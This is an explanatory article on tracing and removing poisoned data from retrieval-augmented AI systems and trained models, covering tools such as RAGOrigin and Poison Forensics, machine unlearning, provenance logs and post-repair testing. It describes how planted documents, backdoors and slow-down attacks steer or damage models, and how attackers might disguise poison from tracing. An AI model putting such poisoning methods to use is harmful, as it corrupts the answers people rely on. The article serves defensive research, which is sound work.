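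Their newer tool, RAGOrigin, scores each document on three measures instead of relying on a language model's judgment: how similar the document is to the question, how well a small language model can predict the question from the document, and how well that model can predict the wrong answer from the document and the question together. RAGOrigin averages the three scores, splits the documents into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and treats the high-scoring group as poison. In the main tests, with nine attacks on five collections, it missed fewer than 1% of planted documents and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean ones it examined. Processing each wrong answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

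These tests were fairly easy in one respect, because the researchers planted five documents per question and gave every blocking attack the same fixed refusal as its goal. They did not test soft failures, where a vague answer might make the third measurement less informative.

RAGOrigin also always splits the documents into two groups, so it flags some even when none are poisoned. The operator should first ask the model the question without any documents. If the model makes the same mistake, the documents probably didn't cause it. This check recognised 97% of ordinary errors.

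Both tools depend on honest reports. An attacker could report correct answers as wrong so that the operator deletes good documents, which would damage the system without any poison. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a person confirm the result before the operator deletes anything.

### Tracing poisoned training data

Tracing is harder in training data because poisoned examples work as a group, and each contributes little. An older method, influence functions, estimates the effect of every example separately. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues tested it on a poisoned CIFAR-10 model in *Poison Forensics* (2022). Fewer than 69% of the images it flagged were poisoned, and it found fewer than 69% of the poisoned images. On ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

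Shan and colleagues' own method starts from one wrong answer and gradually clears innocent data. It sorts the training examples into two clusters according to how each example affects the model's parameters. It then adjusts the model to make it forget one cluster while keeping the rest. Let $x_a$ be the input that the model got wrong, $y_a$ the wrong answer, $F$ the original model, and $F^-$ the model without the cluster. The method clears the cluster if

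$$\ell(F^-(x_a),y_a)\;\le\;\ell(F(x_a),y_a)$$

where a low loss $\ell$ means that the model is confident in the wrong answer. If the model is at least as confident as before, the mistake did not depend on that cluster. The method divides the remaining examples again, and continues until it can't clear any more.

In one backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, the model started with about 91% confidence in the wrong answer (a loss of 0.09). Removing an innocent cluster raised that confidence to about 98% (a loss of 0.02), while removing a poisoned one lowered it to about 0.1% (a loss of 6.91), so the two kinds of cluster were easy to tell apart.

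Shan and colleagues tested the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, using 1,000 wrong answers for each. In every combination, at least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. In the CIFAR-10 attack, which used 5,000 poisoned images, it missed about 55 of them and wrongly flagged about 25 clean images. Tracing took between 2 minutes and 3.5 hours.

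The poisoned examples that the tracing method misses may not matter much. In an attack on face recognition, removing the missed images lowered the attack's success by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for removing the same number of poisoned images chosen at random. Attackers who knew the method could disguise their poison as ordinary data, but the attack usually stopped working before the tracing did.

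*Delta-Influence* (2024) traces poisoned training data from as little as one affected example, then retrains the model without that data. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2025), Jia, Fang and colleagues trace the devices that sent the poison.

### When the damage is spread out

All these methods need a wrong answer that the poison caused, and Shan and colleagues tested theirs only on targeted poisoning and backdoors. Indiscriminate poisoning makes such an answer harder to identify. If it lowers a model's accuracy from 95% to 94%, about five of every six wrong answers would have been wrong anyway, so an investigator who picks one at random will probably choose one that the poison didn't cause.

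Investigators are more likely to find a real lead if they can compare the model with an earlier version. If 2% of questions went from right to wrong between the versions and 1% went from wrong to right, as in the testing example above, chance might explain about half of the newly wrong answers. An investigator who starts from a newly wrong answer therefore has roughly an even chance of following a real lead. Even if the lead is real, thousands of poisoned examples may each have contributed a little to the mistake.

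Shan and colleagues' method might also misclassify such an error as an ordinary one. It classifies a wrong answer as unrelated to poison if forgetting either cluster makes the model less confident in that answer, because ordinary mistakes tend to depend on many parts of the training data. This rule correctly classified every ordinary error in their tests, but an error caused by indiscriminate poisoning could show the same pattern.

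Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAGForensics can't trace attacks that produce random wrong answers, because those answers contain too little information about the documents that led to them. But a small set of documents can affect many different questions, as in the UniC-RAG attack that Tran and colleagues describe. An operator who collected many bad answers could therefore look for documents that keep appearing among their sources.

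### Removing poison from a trained model

If the developer has found all the poison, the most reliable repair is to train the model again without it. Because this can be very expensive, researchers have looked for ways to make an existing model behave as if it had never been trained on certain examples. They call this machine unlearning.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning on several kinds of poisoning, including indiscriminate poisoning. They gave the methods a list of the poisoned examples, which a real developer rarely has. *Position* (2026), a paper on the meaning of "unlearning", reports that the methods often failed to remove the poison's effects across several attacks and types of model. A model can still make mistakes it learned from a false document after it stops repeating the document word for word.

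*MUBox* (2025) also assumes that the developer has identified all the poison. In its tests on CIFAR-10 with flipped labels, one unlearning method kept the model accurate when removing 2,500 poisoned images, but not when removing 5,000. Other methods did better, and the results varied with the type of attack.

A simple unlearning method reverses ordinary training by changing the parameters to raise the loss on the poisoned examples. If it goes too far, it damages the model's other abilities. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), which repairs text-summarising models, therefore tests the model on 500 clean examples after every ten steps. If the model scores below 95% of its score before unlearning, the procedure restores the last saved version. This limit is sensible for a backdoor, which barely affects ordinary performance. After indiscriminate poisoning, the score before unlearning may already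 be too low, so the developer would need to compare the repaired model with one from before the attack.

An attacker may aim to make the repair consume time and computing power. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes a "slow-down attack" by Marchant and colleagues, which uses poison that is hard to remove accurately with a fast unlearning method. When someone asks the developer to delete the poison, the estimated error exceeds the permitted limit, and the developer has to retrain the model fully. This fits MITRE's description of attackers who want their victims to waste resources.

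### When some of the poison is still unknown

Developers will rarely find every poisoned example. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) considers a developer who can check only a random sample of the data. If they check 10,000 of a million examples and find 100 poisoned ones, the full set probably contains about 10,000 poisoned examples, of which about 9,900 are still unidentified. The developer has to use the 100 they found to remove the effect of all 10,000. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that this gets harder as the identified share of the poison shrinks.

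Even retraining can fail, because the new model learns from whatever poison is left. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that this can bring a backdoor back. In the experiment described earlier, for example, 250 documents were enough, so if an attacker had planted 1,000 and the developer found 700, the remaining 300 would still be more than the attacker needed.

Removing only some of the poison should help more against indiscriminate poisoning, whose effect grows with the amount of poison, but the improvement may be small. In Lu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, 3% poison did nearly as much damage as 10%, so cutting the poison from 10% to 3% might recover only about 2 points of accuracy.

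Schoepf and Foster's method needs only part of the poisoned data to be identified, and it lowers accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. That loss may be acceptable when the repair removes a backdoor, but if indiscriminate poisoning has lowered a model's accuracy by one point, the repair could do more harm than the attack.

*Subtract the Corruption* (2025) comes closer to repairing general damage, and it doesn't need the original training data. The developer gathers a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption, such as wrong labels, and briefly trains the damaged model on them to make it worse. If $\theta$ stands for the damaged parameters and $\theta_w$ for the worse ones, the repaired parameters are

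$$\theta-\lambda(\theta_w-\theta)$$

The difference in brackets is the direction the corruption moves the model, and $\lambda$ sets how far to move it back. The method recovered much of the performance that models had lost to wrong labels. But the developer has to know roughly what the poison looked like to imitate it, and carefully designed poison may be harder to imitate than wrong labels.

### Provenance records and saved versions

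A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by keeping provenance records, which show where each piece of data came from and when it entered the system. In May 2025, joint guidance on AI data security from agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand recommended keeping these records in a cryptographically signed log that people can add to but not alter, and using checksums to detect changes to the data. Shan and colleagues stress that operators can't fairly blame a supplier unless the records are accurate and hard to tamper with.

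For example, a company might have an assistant that searches a collection of documents. The company adds about 10,000 documents a month and also trains the model on them, producing a new version on the first of each month. On March 10, an attacker takes over one supplier's account and begins sending poisoned documents. Users notice the bad answers on June 15. The company has received about 32,000 documents since the attack began, including 2,000 from the hijacked account.

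With full records, the company can trace one bad answer to a document and the document to the supplier. It can then check that supplier's earlier deliveries and find that the poison began on March 10. The table shows what it could do with different records.

| What the company kept | Repairing the search | Repairing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sources, entry dates and monthly models | Delete the supplier's 2,000 documents | Restore the March 1 model and train it on the roughly 33,000 other documents received since then |
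| Entry dates and monthly models | Set aside all 32,000 documents until someone has checked them | Restore the March 1 model and add new documents as they pass the check |
| Monthly models only | Delete the documents behind known bad answers and probably miss others | Restore the March 1 model, if tests can identify it as clean, but with no reliable list of new documents to add |
| None of these | Delete the documents behind known bad answers and probably miss others | Try unlearning, or start again from another developer's model |

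Restoring the May 1 model would leave seven weeks of poison in place, even though nobody complained until June. Without dates, the company can look for a clean version by testing each saved model on the questions that went wrong. If the March model answers them correctly and the April model doesn't, the poison probably arrived in March. This works less well for a small general loss of accuracy, because each comparison takes thousands of questions and the damage may have built up gradually.

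If the company had a saved copy of the whole collection from March 1, it could also compare that copy with the current collection to see what had changed, even without entry dates. The comparison would show changes to old documents, which a log of first arrivals would not record.

The company has to record each document's entry date itself, because an attacker can put any date on a document. It also has to block the hijacked account, or the next delivery will poison the data again.

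### Showing that the repair worked

After a repair, the operator should ask the original questions again, along with reworded versions and other questions on the same subjects. If the system gives no poisoned answers to 300 randomly chosen questions of this kind, the operator can be about 95% confident that the remaining failure rate is below 1%.

The operator also needs to check that the answers are right. Zhang and colleagues report that removing the documents RAGOrigin flagged cut the success rate of most attacks to zero, but they counted an attack as successful only if the system gave the attacker's answer. The system could still give a different wrong answer, as often happened when the CoordGuard filter removed planted passages.

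The operator could give people a reason to rely on the system again by publishing a report on when the poison entered, when someone noticed it, which products and subjects it affected, and how the operator removed it. Test results from before the attack, during it, and after the repair would show whether performance had recovered. These results would be more convincing if an outside evaluator had chosen the questions and kept some of them secret. The operator should also acknowledge what it doesn't know, such as whether some of the poison is still in the training data.

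No published experiment appears to have tested whether this kind of disclosure makes people rely on a poisoned system again. Research on robots suggests that a specific explanation works better than a vague one, but a detailed report could also alarm users who had never seen a bad answer. A researcher could test this by giving people different reports about the same repaired system and recording how often they accept its answers. The study should include people who had stopped using the system, because they no longer see its answers and so can't learn from them that it has improved.
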